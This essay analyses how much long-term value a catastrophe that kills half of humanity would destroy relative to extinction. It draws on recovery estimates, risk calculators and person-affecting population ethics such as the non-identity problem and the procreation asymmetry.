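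Haydn Belfield reviewed the subject in a 2023 book chapter and gave his conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks extinction after a collapse and permanent failure to recover are both unlikely, though he can't rule them out. He is more concerned about the ethics and politics of the world that recovers.

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research and MacAskill gave guidance on it, so their three estimates are not independent.

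### Likelier disasters and smaller losses

Even a small chance that civilization never recovers could matter a great deal if survivable catastrophes are much more likely than extinction. Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, made this argument in 2015 in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He was replying to people who thought anyone concerned with the far future should work almost entirely on preventing extinction, and he favoured a "dual focus" that also covers events that kill hundreds of millions of people.

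For each kind of event, the expected long-term loss from failed recovery is the chance of the event multiplied by the chance that civilization never recovers from it. If a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is 50 times as likely as one that kills everyone, the two contribute equally to the total loss when the smaller one has a 2% chance of preventing recovery. Beckstead gave no numbers for this, but he thought that recovery was much more likely than not and that, for almost every kind of risk, smaller disasters were far more probable than extinction. He therefore thought the expected losses from the two were roughly comparable.

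He made a possible exception for advanced AI, which he thought might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given one reason: people in bunkers could survive a war or a plague, but a hostile superintelligence could seek them out.

Beckstead's case for doubting recovery is mostly that nobody fully understands why science, living standards and political freedom advanced so quickly over the last few centuries. He compares humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling and hopes it will become a great redwood, but who has little experience of saplings and no idea how they work. If the sapling survived losing 40% of its branches, or going without water for 20% longer than ever before, its owner still could not be confident that it would reach full height.

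The experts Beckstead consulted disagreed about how fragile this progress is. The historian David Christian thought that some general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. He pointed to four largely separate regions of the world that had developed along similar lines, though at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that industrialization needed Europe's unusual scientific culture of experimenting, questioning authority and seeking practical uses for discoveries. He believed that without this culture, no other country would have developed antibiotics or digital computers.

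Mokyr's view makes recovery look less certain, but survivors would not have to repeat everything Europe did. They could build a generator from a textbook without knowing how to discover electromagnetism. Scientific culture would matter most once they had learned what the books could teach them and needed to make new discoveries. Since most of the future's value lies beyond the present level of technology, a civilization could recover by the usual definition and still fall short of a great future.

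The best historical test is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans by A Happier World's account, and as many as 60% by GiveWell's. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting harm to its technology or economy. Beckstead thought this was weak evidence about a similar disaster today, because rapid progress had not yet begun, so the plague could not have interrupted it. A reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that historians usually credit the plague with helping the survivors, because labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that this did not affect his point. The Black Death shows that a society can lose a third or more of its people without falling apart, but not whether modern research and industry would survive the same loss. No event since then has tested that, because the world wars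 and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population.

Beckstead also described how progress might stop. Science depends on talented students, institutions that fund research, and skills that researchers learn from one another and seldom write down. These are concentrated in fairly few places. If a catastrophe hit those places especially hard, research might stall for decades or fall back to its pre-industrial pace. Many people could survive and keep much of their technology, and the damage might not be obvious at first.

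A long stall would leave humanity exposed to further disasters, including those caused by weapons people already knew how to make. A society that kept its power stations but stopped inventing might also burn nearly all its fossil fuels before it found a replacement, and then have nothing left to start again with. Or scientific institutions might never return, in which case space settlement would never happen. Beckstead called these ideas very speculative and gave no probabilities for them, so by themselves they do not show that failure is likely.

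Shulman agreed that the two kinds of disaster could cause comparable total losses, but he pointed out in a comment that this does not settle where extra effort would do the most good. Governments and other institutions mostly ignore the additional long-term harm of extinction, so they may have left good opportunities untouched, such as research into nuclear winter or the most extreme climate change.

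Beckstead doubted that the difference in neglect was large. Few people were working on engineered pandemics of any size, for example, and preventing the worst nuclear winters mostly means preventing war between the United States and Russia, which already gets a lot of attention. He thought Shulman's point applied best to shelters meant to help people survive an event that would otherwise kill everyone, but his earlier research had found limited scope for building more of them. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one factor among several. Their exchange was about where to spend additional money, so it doesn't change how much value each catastrophe would destroy.

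### The case that permanent collapse is extremely unlikely

Vasco Grilo, who has published quantitative estimates of catastrophic risks, thinks that concern about permanent collapse is greatly exaggerated, at least where advanced AI is not involved. He thinks permanent collapse would require enormous losses of both people and infrastructure, and that hardly any plausible event would cause both. He puts the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 1 in 300,000. A pandemic would leave buildings and machines standing, and he thinks only an improbably deadly disease would frighten people enough to let them decay.

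These estimates mostly concern how likely such a disaster is. Someone could accept them all and still think civilization would have a 10% chance of never recovering from the example catastrophe. Grilo's low probabilities would then make the catastrophe a less urgent danger, but wouldn't reduce the expected loss of long-term value if it happened.

In a separate argument, Grilo says recovery is possible even after human extinction, because another intelligent species might evolve. Based on the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, he assumes this would take 132 million years on average and that a billion years are available. The chance that no such species appears is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. He expects the chance of permanent failure to be even lower after a less severe disaster.

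The result depends heavily on how long the Earth stays suitable for intelligent life. With 500 million years instead of a billion, the same formula gives a 2% chance of failure, and with 100 million years it gives 47%. The evolution of human-level intelligence may also have been a fluke, in which case the time since the last mass extinction is a poor guide to how long it would take to evolve again. The argument does more to reduce the estimated loss from extinction than to raise humanity's own chances of recovery. If another species would probably build an equally good future, then the loss from extinction, which is the unit used here, is itself small.

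### The example at three chances of recovery

If a recovered civilization has the same prospects as today's, the expected loss from the example catastrophe is the tiny loss from delay plus the expected loss from the chance that civilization never recovers. The table shows this total for three chances of recovery. The third column gives the delay that would cause the same loss on the billion-year horizon. The last column shows how many times as likely as extinction the catastrophe would have to be to cause the same expected loss.

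| Chance of recovery | Cost in units of extinction | Equivalent delay | Likelihood relative to extinction for equal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1 million years | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 0.05 | 50 million years | 20 times |
| 80% | 0.2 | 200 million years | 5 times |

A 99.9% chance of recovery is near the top of the range in Rodriguez's draft, and 95% is MacAskill's estimate if coal is accessible. Both estimates are for a more severe collapse than the one in the example, which leaves half of humanity alive with the technology of two centuries ago, so 80% looks pessimistic. It would be easier to defend if the catastrophe also came with extreme warming, or if many of the four billion survivors died in the following years.

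Parfit's ranking holds in every row, since even with an 80% chance of recovery, extinction is five times as bad as the example catastrophe. But the case for working almost entirely on extinction is strong only in the first row. With a 95% chance of recovery, the catastrophe would account for more of the expected loss than extinction if it were more than 20 times as likely. Beckstead's argument suggests that this could be true for pandemics and nuclear war.

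Nobody can choose between the rows with much confidence, and even a small probability of a pessimistic row being right can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of recovery is 99.9%, but gives a 10% probability to its being only 80%. The average chance of recovery is then about 97.9%, and the expected loss is about 0.021 units. Of that, 0.02 units come from the 80% estimate, which this person thinks is probably wrong.

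## Whether a rebuilt civilization has worse prospects

A civilization that regains today's technology also regains nuclear weapons and the means to engineer a pandemic. Humanity has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and has not yet destroyed civilization with them. After the example catastrophe, the survivors' descendants would have to get through a similar period again to reach our present position, perhaps with less fuel and different politics. The formula for c includes this added risk in s, the proportional fall in prospects after recovery. With a 95% chance of recovery, raising s from zero to 0.3 raises c from 0.05 units of extinction to about a third of a unit.

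A danger adds to s only if it is greater for the rebuilt civilization than for ours. For example, both would have to make the transition to advanced AI. If the chance of disaster in that transition is the same for both, it lowers their prospects in the same proportion and doesn't affect s. So s depends on the dangers that humanity has already survived and would face again, and on any change in how well people would handle the dangers still ahead of us.

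### The chance of success from each starting point

Most research on collapse stops at the point where survivors have regained modern technology. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that people who care about the long-term future should ask instead how likely humanity is to end up living around many stars. The author, who writes on the EA Forum under that name, had already built two calculators for estimating this. They sort civilizations into six states:

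- Preindustrial: technology from before the first industrial revolution.
- Industrial: technology like that of the first industrial revolution, but no weapons that could bring civilization down.
- Time of perils: such weapons are within reach, and humanity does not yet have two self-sustaining settlements far enough apart for one to survive a disaster at the other. We have been in this state since 1945.
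- Multiplanetary: at least two such settlements exist, and either could found new ones if the other were lost.
- Interstellar: self-sustaining colonies exist around different stars, or humanity has become secure in some other way.
- Extinct.

The user enters a probability for each move from one state to another. The chance of eventual success from any state is then the average of the chances from the states that could come next, weighted by how likely each one is. That chance is 1 in the interstellar state and 0 in the extinct state, which is enough to solve for the others. If P is the chance of success today and P′ is the chance after a setback, the setback destroys 1 − P′/P times as much expected value as extinction would. This treats an interstellar future as equally valuable whoever reaches it, and everything short of it as negligible.

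The simpler calculator lets the user give later times of perils different odds from the present one. With the author's own inputs, it produced these results:

| Starting point | Chance of eventual success | Cost in units of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial restart | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Industrial restart | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| A later time of perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The author describes these as early estimates that nobody should take too seriously. The industrial restart most closely matches the example catastrophe, since the world of 200 years ago had steam engines but nothing like a nuclear bomb.

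The costs in the table are estimates of c as a whole, because they already include the chance that civilization never recovers. We can separate that chance from the prospects after recovery, because a restarted civilization has to pass through a later time of perils before it can succeed. Dividing 0.27 by 0.28 gives a 96% chance that it reaches that period after an industrial restart. Failed recovery therefore accounts for only about 0.04 of the 0.48 units. The other 0.44 come from the assumption that a later time of perils would offer a 0.28 chance of success, compared with 0.52 for the present one.

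The second, more detailed calculator has about 65 inputs, counts earlier collapses and tracks progress through the time of perils year by year. The author ran it with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs, and David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, supplied a third set.

| Inputs | Chance of success today | Chance after an industrial restart | Cost of an industrial restart | Cost of a preindustrial restart |
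| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Author, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Under the pessimistic inputs, which are closer to the author's best guess, resources are so depleted that a single large shock could reverse industrialization. Under the optimistic ones, rebuilding is fairly easy, at least the first time. Estimates of the value lost from the same setback therefore range from 0.02 to 0.35 units, and no historical data can show which inputs are right, because no industrial civilization has ever collapsed and rebuilt. The calculators also don't treat AI as a separate danger. The author thinks AI differs from the other dangers because it would probably lead quickly to extinction or to lasting safety, or else become one more powerful tool that people could misuse.

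### Going through the dangerous years twice

*Fruit-picking* uses the same survival formula as Thorstad's model, but counts years instead of centuries and collapses instead of extinctions. If the chance of collapse in each dangerous year is r, a civilization that needs N more such years to reach safety has a (1 − r)^N chance of getting there without a collapse.

Suppose that r is 0.3% and that the dangerous period lasts 120 years, from 1945 to 2065. We have about 40 years left, so our chance of surviving them is 0.997^40, or 89%. A civilization starting the period again has to survive all 120 years, and its chance is 0.997^120, or 70%. Its prospects are about 21% lower than ours, so s is 0.21. This result doesn't depend on when safety arrives, because the rebuilt civilization always has to survive 80 more dangerous years than we do.

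Arepo argues that rebuilding civilization would probably take longer than building it the first time, and illustrates why with a civilization that lives on the fruit of one very tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders as they go. If the civilization collapses and its ladders are lost, its successors must start with apples that are already hard to reach. The apples represent resources such as fossil fuels and the phosphorus in fertilizer, which farms wash into the sea. Much of the metal left behind might also corrode within about 500 years, and if each round of recycling loses 5%, about half is gone after 13 rounds.

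The essay represents this as a multiplier on the length of the dangerous period. A multiplier of four lengthens that period from 120 years to 480. The table shows the resulting fall in prospects, s, for each multiplier the essay considers.

| Length of the second dangerous period | s at 0.1% risk a year | s at 0.3% risk a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the first | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 times as long | 0.12 | 0.32 |
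| 4 times as long | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 16 times as long | 0.85 | almost 1 |

If the lower rows applied, a collapse would be nearly as bad as extinction, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to the example catastrophe. Arepo says that it is extremely hard to estimate the multiplier even to within orders of magnitude. Four billion survivors who recover in about two centuries would also still find much of today's metal in usable form. A commenter pointed out that the apple tree analogy is a better argument about whether people can rebuild the ladders than about what happens afterwards, because the missing low apples matter much less once people have long ladders again. The author accepted this.

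The calculation also assumes that a year of slow progress is as dangerous as a year at today's pace. That is reasonable for nuclear war, which is a state risk, but not for the dangers of new inventions, because a civilization that takes four times as long to make the same discoveries still makes each one only once.

The yearly risk is at least as uncertain as the multiplier. Arepo's figures of 0.1% and 0.3% come from adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. A third figure, 1.6%, is based on the Cold War's near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, a Soviet submarine needed the consent of three officers to launch a nuclear weapon, and only Vasily Arkhipov refused. Two decades later, Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile strike, which was a false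 alarm. Rough odds for each incident give a 35% chance of getting through all three, equivalent to a risk of 1.3% a year over 80 years. Arepo raised this to 1.6% to allow for other incidents and other weapons. At that rate, repeating the 80 years would cut humanity's prospects by almost three quarters. But the method counts every bad outcome as the end of civilization, and a single launch from a submarine might not have led to a full nuclear war.

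A second collapse need not be final either. In the earlier example with 0.3% risk and no depletion, suppose that half of all disasters kill everyone and the other half let the survivors start the dangerous period again with equally good chances. Prospects then fall by 12% instead of 21%. If survivors could always start again on equal terms, they would eventually succeed, and each collapse would only delay them. Repeated collapse therefore does lasting harm only if some disasters are fatal or each attempt is harder than the last. Depletion could make later attempts much harder. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a multiplier of four, the second civilization has a 62% chance of reaching safety without another collapse, but the third has only 15%.

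The same reasoning applies to much smaller setbacks. In an example from the work behind the calculators, a depression delays progress by ten years while the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, which adds about two percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse lowers humanity's prospects by a fifth, the depression reduces long-term value by about 0.004 units. That is a larger loss than the example catastrophe causes if the chance of recovery is 99.9% and nothing else changes.

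### Values and politics after a collapse

Even a rebuilt civilization that settles the stars might create a worse future than ours would have. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues more generally that people can make the long-term future better or worse without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe. A change of values therefore belongs in s even if it doesn't affect survival.

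In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asked readers to imagine that civilization collapses in 100 worlds like ours and regains its technology in all of them, and then to estimate how many would end up with worse, similar or better values. If 30 of the worlds had futures half as valuable as ours would have been, 60 had futures about as valuable, and 10 had futures 50% more valuable, the average loss would be 10%, so changed values alone would make s equal to 0.1. Temporary changes don't count, so a world that is harsher for two centuries and then returns to its old course counts as "similar".

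In the 2015 GiveWell post, Beckstead gave reasons to expect the average to be worse. Democracy, religious toleration, the abolition of slavery and women's rights all made unusual progress in the last few centuries. He guessed that historians would agree even less about what caused this progress than about what caused industrialization. A catastrophe that hit open societies hardest could leave authoritarian states with a larger share of the world's power, and advanced technology might later make authoritarian rule permanent.

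Beckstead also worried that the long decline in wars between states could reverse while weapons kept improving. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. A programme that large with more advanced biology could cause the extinction that the first catastrophe did not. A violent, authoritarian world might also develop advanced AI, with less capable and less thoughtful scientists in charge. He thought this would make a superintelligence with the wrong goals considerably more likely.

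Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) makes a similar argument about war and AI. The American, Soviet, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli nuclear programmes all grew out of wars or hostile rivalries. War brings public money and a willingness to take risks, and it makes agreements between rivals harder to reach. Tomasik expects the same conditions to produce a race to build AI. His guesses for how much worse that would make the future range from 10% to 1,000%, so they are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

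How much of this damage would last depends on whether humane societies tend to win in the long run. Tomasik discusses the argument of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that growth at the technological frontier needs institutions that include most people. If they are right, open societies would probably come to lead a rebuilt world too. Tomasik finds this plausible but not certain, and cites China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy. He thinks conflict would push survivors to regain technology more reliably than anything would push them to regain democracy.

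Tomasik calls such catastrophes "a roll of the dice" on how society develops. That description fits a restart from scattered farming villages better than the example catastrophe, in which four billion survivors would keep many of their laws, religions and books, and some countries would probably keep their governments. Values could still drift over two centuries of hardship, but they would start from where they are now.

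### How a setback could help

Humanity might also do better the second time, perhaps because people would take the catastrophe as a warning and prepare for worse ones. Beckstead replied that people tend to learn narrow lessons. Advocates of better pandemic defences often cite the 1918 flu, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann objected in the comments that the flu was not a failure of international cooperation, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach people to cooperate more generally. Beckstead doubted this too. Failures of cooperation have probably contributed to many devastating wars, and these do not seem to have made countries much better at dealing with climate change.

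A setback might also give institutions more time to mature before AI arrives. This would help if the catastrophe damaged industry more than science and social progress. Beckstead answered that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more. Mindermann replied that a few extra centuries might improve that quality. Someone who expects today's institutions to be unprepared for AI could even think a setback is the only path to a good outcome.

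Beckstead accepted that there might be more time for improvement, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress. His best guess was that civilization was on course to be reasonably well prepared, which left more room for things to get worse than better. Anyone less confident about the present course than Beckstead was in 2015 will find Mindermann's argument stronger.

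Historically, one disaster has often led to another, which lends Beckstead some support. Colin Rust noted in the same discussion that the First World War arguably helped cause or worsen both the 1918 flu pandemic and the Second World War. If a catastrophe killed four billion people, institutions may not mature much in the century that followed.

Old technology could be a more dependable advantage. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested informally that refined materials and abandoned machines might make development as easy the second time as the first, or easier. Arepo thinks the benefit would be small, because scattered scrap is harder to collect than ore from a mine and much of it would be lost within a few centuries. Knowledge may matter more than scrap, since it could shorten the dangerous period. If people who already knew what to build repeated our last 80 years of development in 40, then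 at 0.3% risk a year their prospects would fall by 11% rather than 21%.

That advantage depends on which knowledge survives. Survivors who knew how to build powerful AI but had lost the research on making it safe could be worse off than survivors who had lost both. In some of the forum author's simulations, prospects improve slightly in a second or third time of perils, for example because old machines help people rebuild useful technologies faster than weapons. But survivors first have to get through the aftermath of the collapse, and the losses in that period may outweigh the later improvement.

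### The range for the example catastrophe

To combine these effects, we multiply the chance of recovery by the chance of surviving the extra dangerous years and by a factor for how different values and institutions change prospects. The result is the share of the future's expected value that remains, and c is the share lost. The direct loss from a 200-year delay is too small to affect the figures. We count the extra danger in s, not in d. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

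| Case | Chance of recovery | Extra dangerous years | Values and institutions | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy recovery | 99.9% | 80 at 0.01% a year | unchanged | 0.01 |
| Middle | 98% | 80 at 0.1% a year | 5% worse | 0.14 |
| Hard recovery | 95% | 130 at 0.3% a year | 20% worse | 0.49 |
| Wiser second attempt | 98% | 80 at 0.1% a year | 20% better | −0.09 |

On these assumptions, the catastrophe destroys between almost nothing and about half as much value as extinction would, except in the case where it does good. The top of the range is close to the simpler calculator's 0.48 units, but only several pessimistic inputs together produce it.

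The yearly risk during the repeated period has the largest effect on c. If we change only that input in the middle case, c is 0.08 at a yearly risk of 0.01% and 0.58 at 1%. Changing only the chance of recovery has less effect: c is 0.12 if recovery is 99.9% likely and 0.30 if it is 80% likely. Depletion can also have a large effect. If it made the second dangerous period four times as long, c in the middle case would be 0.40.

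A catastrophe would increase expected long-term value, making c negative, only if the rebuilt civilization's better values and institutions outweighed both the chance of failed recovery and the extra danger. With the middle case's figures for these two risks, better values and institutions would have to raise the chance of a great future by about 11% in relative terms. Whether they could depends on our current chance. If it is already 90%, even a rebuilt civilization certain to succeed after surviving the extra years would only bring c to about zero. If our chance is 30% and a rebuilt civilization's would be 40%, c is about −0.21.

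A catastrophe can therefore destroy long-term value in expectation even if values would probably improve afterwards. A reply in the discussion of *Odds of recovering values after collapse* considers someone who is at least 70% sure that values would be better after a collapse. Suppose prospects would be 20% better if this person is right and 20% worse if not. At 70% confidence, the average improvement is 8%, and the catastrophe still destroys about 0.02 units.

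All of this assumes the future is worth having. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering and expects space settlement to spread it, extinction might not be a loss, and measuring harm in units of extinction would be misleading. Tomasik, writing from a similar viewpoint, at first thought that preventing catastrophes might still be worthwhile because wars and AI races could make the future crueller. In a note added in 2015, he said he had become less hopeful that prevention was worthwhile, mainly because some catastrophes, such as malicious uses of biotechnology, had a real chance of killing everyone.

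## The same catastrophe counted by its effects on people now alive

The impersonal calculation left out the four billion deaths in the example catastrophe because they were too few to affect the total. On the present-generation account, these deaths make up most of the loss. If the people who die would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, they lose 160 billion life-years in total. Extinction would destroy 320 billion, so the example is half as bad as extinction even before we count what happens to the survivors.

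### Life-years lost by the dead and the survivors

The average of 40 years is a round figure. Lewis (2018) estimated 32.5 years in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* by subtracting a mean age of 38 from a world life expectancy of 70.5. With his figure, the loss in the example is 130 billion life-years, still half the loss from extinction.

Who dies matters more by this measure. Suppose that people's remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, with an average of 40. If the catastrophe killed the half of humanity with the least time left, the victims would lose an average of 20 years each, for a total of 80 billion life-years. If it killed the other half, the total would be 240 billion. A famine that mostly killed children could destroy up to three times as many life-years as a pandemic that mostly killed the old, even if both left the same number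 of survivors.

If hunger, grief and illness also made the rest of the survivors' lives a quarter less valuable, that loss would equal another 40 billion life-years, and the whole catastrophe would be 63% as bad as extinction. If their lives became half as valuable, the figure would be 75%. For people now alive taken together, the catastrophe could be worse than extinction only if the survivors' remaining lives were, on average, worse than no life at all.

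Parfit judged the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone to be greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Counting the life-years lost by people now alive reverses that ranking. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, the 99% war destroys 316.8 billion life-years and extinction destroys 320 billion. The step from peace to the 99% war is therefore 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. Hardship among the 80 million survivors would make the second step even smaller.

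### Why the long recovery drops out

Whether the chance of eventual recovery is 99.9% or 80% makes no difference to this total. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century, unless medicine greatly extends their lives, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. They have a stake in how quickly the survivors restore food, power and medicine in the first few decades, but almost none in whether civilization regains its old technology after 200 years.

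Billions of other people would be born into a poorer and more dangerous world during those two centuries. Almost none of them would have existed without the catastrophe, so it is hard to say that it would be bad for them, even though that seems obvious.

Like the energy policy in Parfit's nuclear-waste case, the catastrophe would change who is born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay in conception would probably lead to a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born if railways and motor cars had never been invented. An event that killed half of all potential parents and disrupted the lives of the rest would affect far more conceptions than railways did, and much faster.

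A woman born in the ruins 50 years after the catastrophe is therefore no worse off because of it, as long as her life is worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An event can lower the quality of life for many generations without being worse for anyone in them.

Bostrom notes one exception for embryos and fetuses, which are not yet persons on his account but may become persons whose lives our actions affect. Children conceived before the catastrophe and born after it could therefore count among its victims.

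### Which people count

Person-affecting views differ over where to draw the line, and the differences matter most for people born into the ruins.

The strictest version is the present-generation account, which gives no weight to anyone born later, even someone whose life would be miserable. It also makes later catastrophes seem less serious, as Lewis points out, because some of the people now alive will have died of other causes by then. If remaining lifetimes are spread evenly as before, the example catastrophe takes 160 billion life-years from people now alive if it happens today, 90 billion if it happens in 20 years, and 40 billion if it happens in 40 years. If it happens in 80 years, it takes none from them, even though it would still kill half of the people alive at the time.

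A second version counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose. Lewis's example is a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. If planting it doesn't change who is born in the meantime, its victims will exist either way, and planting it makes them worse off. On this version, the example catastrophe would destroy about the same number of life-years whenever it struck, if population and lifespans stayed as they are. People born after it still wouldn't count, because they would exist only if it happened.

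In practice this version is close to the strict one, for the reason Bostrom gave. A long delay to advanced AI would affect so much that, unlike a buried bomb, it would soon change who is born. Nearly everyone who counts under this version would therefore already be alive when the choice was made.

Some philosophers try to avoid this by comparing people under a shared description. The people living in 2150 after a catastrophe would be worse off than the people living in 2150 without one, even though they would be different people. This comparison would bring the generations born after the catastrophe back into the calculation. Parfit doubted that it explained anything, because no familiar moral principle implies that we wrong somebody by making a description apply to a worse-off person.

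On the third, asymmetric version, adding a life that is not worth living makes the outcome worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with first formulating this pair of claims, in 1967. On this view, people born after the catastrophe make the outcome worse only if their lives are so bad that it would have been better for them never to exist.

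Even then, there could be fewer lives not worth living in the generations after the catastrophe, so simply counting them would make the catastrophe look like an improvement despite the worse conditions. If 1% of eight billion people have such lives, the total is 80 million. If the share rises to 1.5% after the catastrophe but only four billion people remain, the total is 60 million.

### Parfit's objection and the replies to it

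Narveson gave the best-known summary of the person-affecting idea: we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Much of its appeal comes from ordinary decisions about having children. A theory that adds up all wellbeing can require parents to keep having children even when each new child makes life much worse for the older ones, and few people would accept that duty.

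On a larger scale, the same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Defenders of the impersonal view reply that almost every credible theory of population implies some version of it. If so, the conclusion is not a special reason to prefer person-affecting views, though most philosophers still find it hard to accept.

Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views, which the nuclear-waste case illustrates, was that they permit too much. He made the same point about a community that uses up its natural resources. That choice makes life much worse after two centuries but is worse for no particular person, so on a person-affecting view it is not wrong.

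David Heyd and David Boonin accept the conclusion that Parfit rejected. Boonin tries to make it easier to believe by suggesting that we judge such cases by habit and forget how they differ from ordinary ones. Ordinarily, when someone's action leaves people badly off, it has made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford entry replies that philosophers who have the difference clearly in mind still think depleting the resources is wrong.

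Heyd adds that a choice that lowers the quality of life of people who owe their existence to it usually harms other people too. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may not have made that child worse off, but may still injure a neighbour's child. This reply works especially well for the example catastrophe, because its four billion victims existed beforehand, so we can show that causing it would be wrong without appealing to later generations. The interests of later generations matter when we ask how bad the catastrophe is and whether a slow recovery is worse than a quick one.

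Other philosophers try to show that people born after the catastrophe have a complaint even though they are not worse off. Some do this by appealing to rights. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell a man a ticket because of the man's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but it still violated his rights. Similarly, people who start a devastating war might violate the rights of children later born with radiation disease, even though those children would not have existed without the war.

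Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. Critics also worry that the argument implies too many births are wrong. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would seem to act wrongly by having a child. One answer is that the wrong lies in exploiting the child, and the couple do not do that. That answer would apply to leaders who started a war for their own gain, but less clearly to someone who released a virus by accident.

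Elizabeth Harman argues instead that causing someone to be in pain, ill or disabled harms that person even if they would otherwise never have existed. Her account works well for radiation disease. Critics ask which conditions count as harms, and how the account distinguishes a pointless wound from the incision in a life-saving heart operation.

If either approach succeeds, the loss in the example includes more than the life-years of people now alive, because some people born during the rebuilding also have complaints. But neither approach counts the happy lives that never begin if civilization fails to recover, which are the main loss on the impersonal view.

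In 2017 Parfit proposed a principle that could restore it. Under it, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. If coming into existence with a good life counts as a benefit, then extinction prevents an enormous total benefit. Parfit presented this as only one principle among several. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of such mixed views in general, nobody has specified how to balance the different values, so we can't yet test what they imply.

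### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

The asymmetric view seems to have the alarming consequence that extinction would be better than survival. If humanity continues, at least a few future people will have miserable lives, which count against continuing, while happy lives don't count in its favor. Nils Holtug made this argument with a case in which the last generation simply decides not to have children. Applied to catastrophes, the argument suggests that a recoverable one has a disadvantage that extinction lacks.

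Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this reasoning fails because it assumes that a bad thing combined with a neutral thing must be bad overall. People who accept the asymmetry already have reason to reject that assumption.

To see why, consider what it could mean to call an extra happy life neutral. It can't mean that the world with the extra life is exactly as good as the world without it. If adding someone with a welfare of 5 left the world exactly as good, and adding the same person with a welfare of 6 did too, then those two larger worlds would be equally good. But one of them is clearly better. "Neutral" must therefore mean that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good. Mogensen then compares three outcomes:

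| Outcome | Existing person | First new person | Second new person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: nobody added | 5 | none | none |
| B: two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C: one miserable and one very good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

C is plausibly better than B, because the same people exist in both and one gains more than the other loses. A is not better than B, because the lives added in B are worth living and therefore neutral. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C, even though C contains a miserable life. The happy life has offset the badness of the miserable one. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

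Greedy neutrality can also absorb good things. If we start again with one person whose welfare is 5, neutrality implies that raising it to 6 while adding someone at 1 is not an improvement, even though the first person gains and the addition is supposed to be neutral. A world with both people at 5 would be better than the resulting world, since it has more total welfare and no inequality, yet by neutrality it is not better than the starting point. Mogensen concludes that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that humanity's survival is desirable, even if every future life would be worth living.

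Broome sees greediness as a reason to reject neutrality altogether. Most large choices affect how many people will live, and if changes in that number can cancel other important effects, we can't set those changes aside as neutral. The example catastrophe would change the future population enormously, so on a greedy view even four billion deaths might not make the outcome worse overall. The present-generation account avoids this problem by leaving later people out of the sum, but it therefore ignores their misery too.

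Defenders of the asymmetry also have to explain why misery and happiness differ. If a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, a happy life would seem to be good for that person. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) remark in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* that an adequate theoretical defence has been surprisingly hard to find, although many non-utilitarian philosophers accept the view.

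Johann Frick, whose defence they discuss, argues in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) that our reasons to give people wellbeing depend on those people existing. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. If we create someone, we have reason to make sure their life goes well. Creating someone whose life is bound to be miserable guarantees that we will fail to do this, while not creating a happy person involves no such failure.

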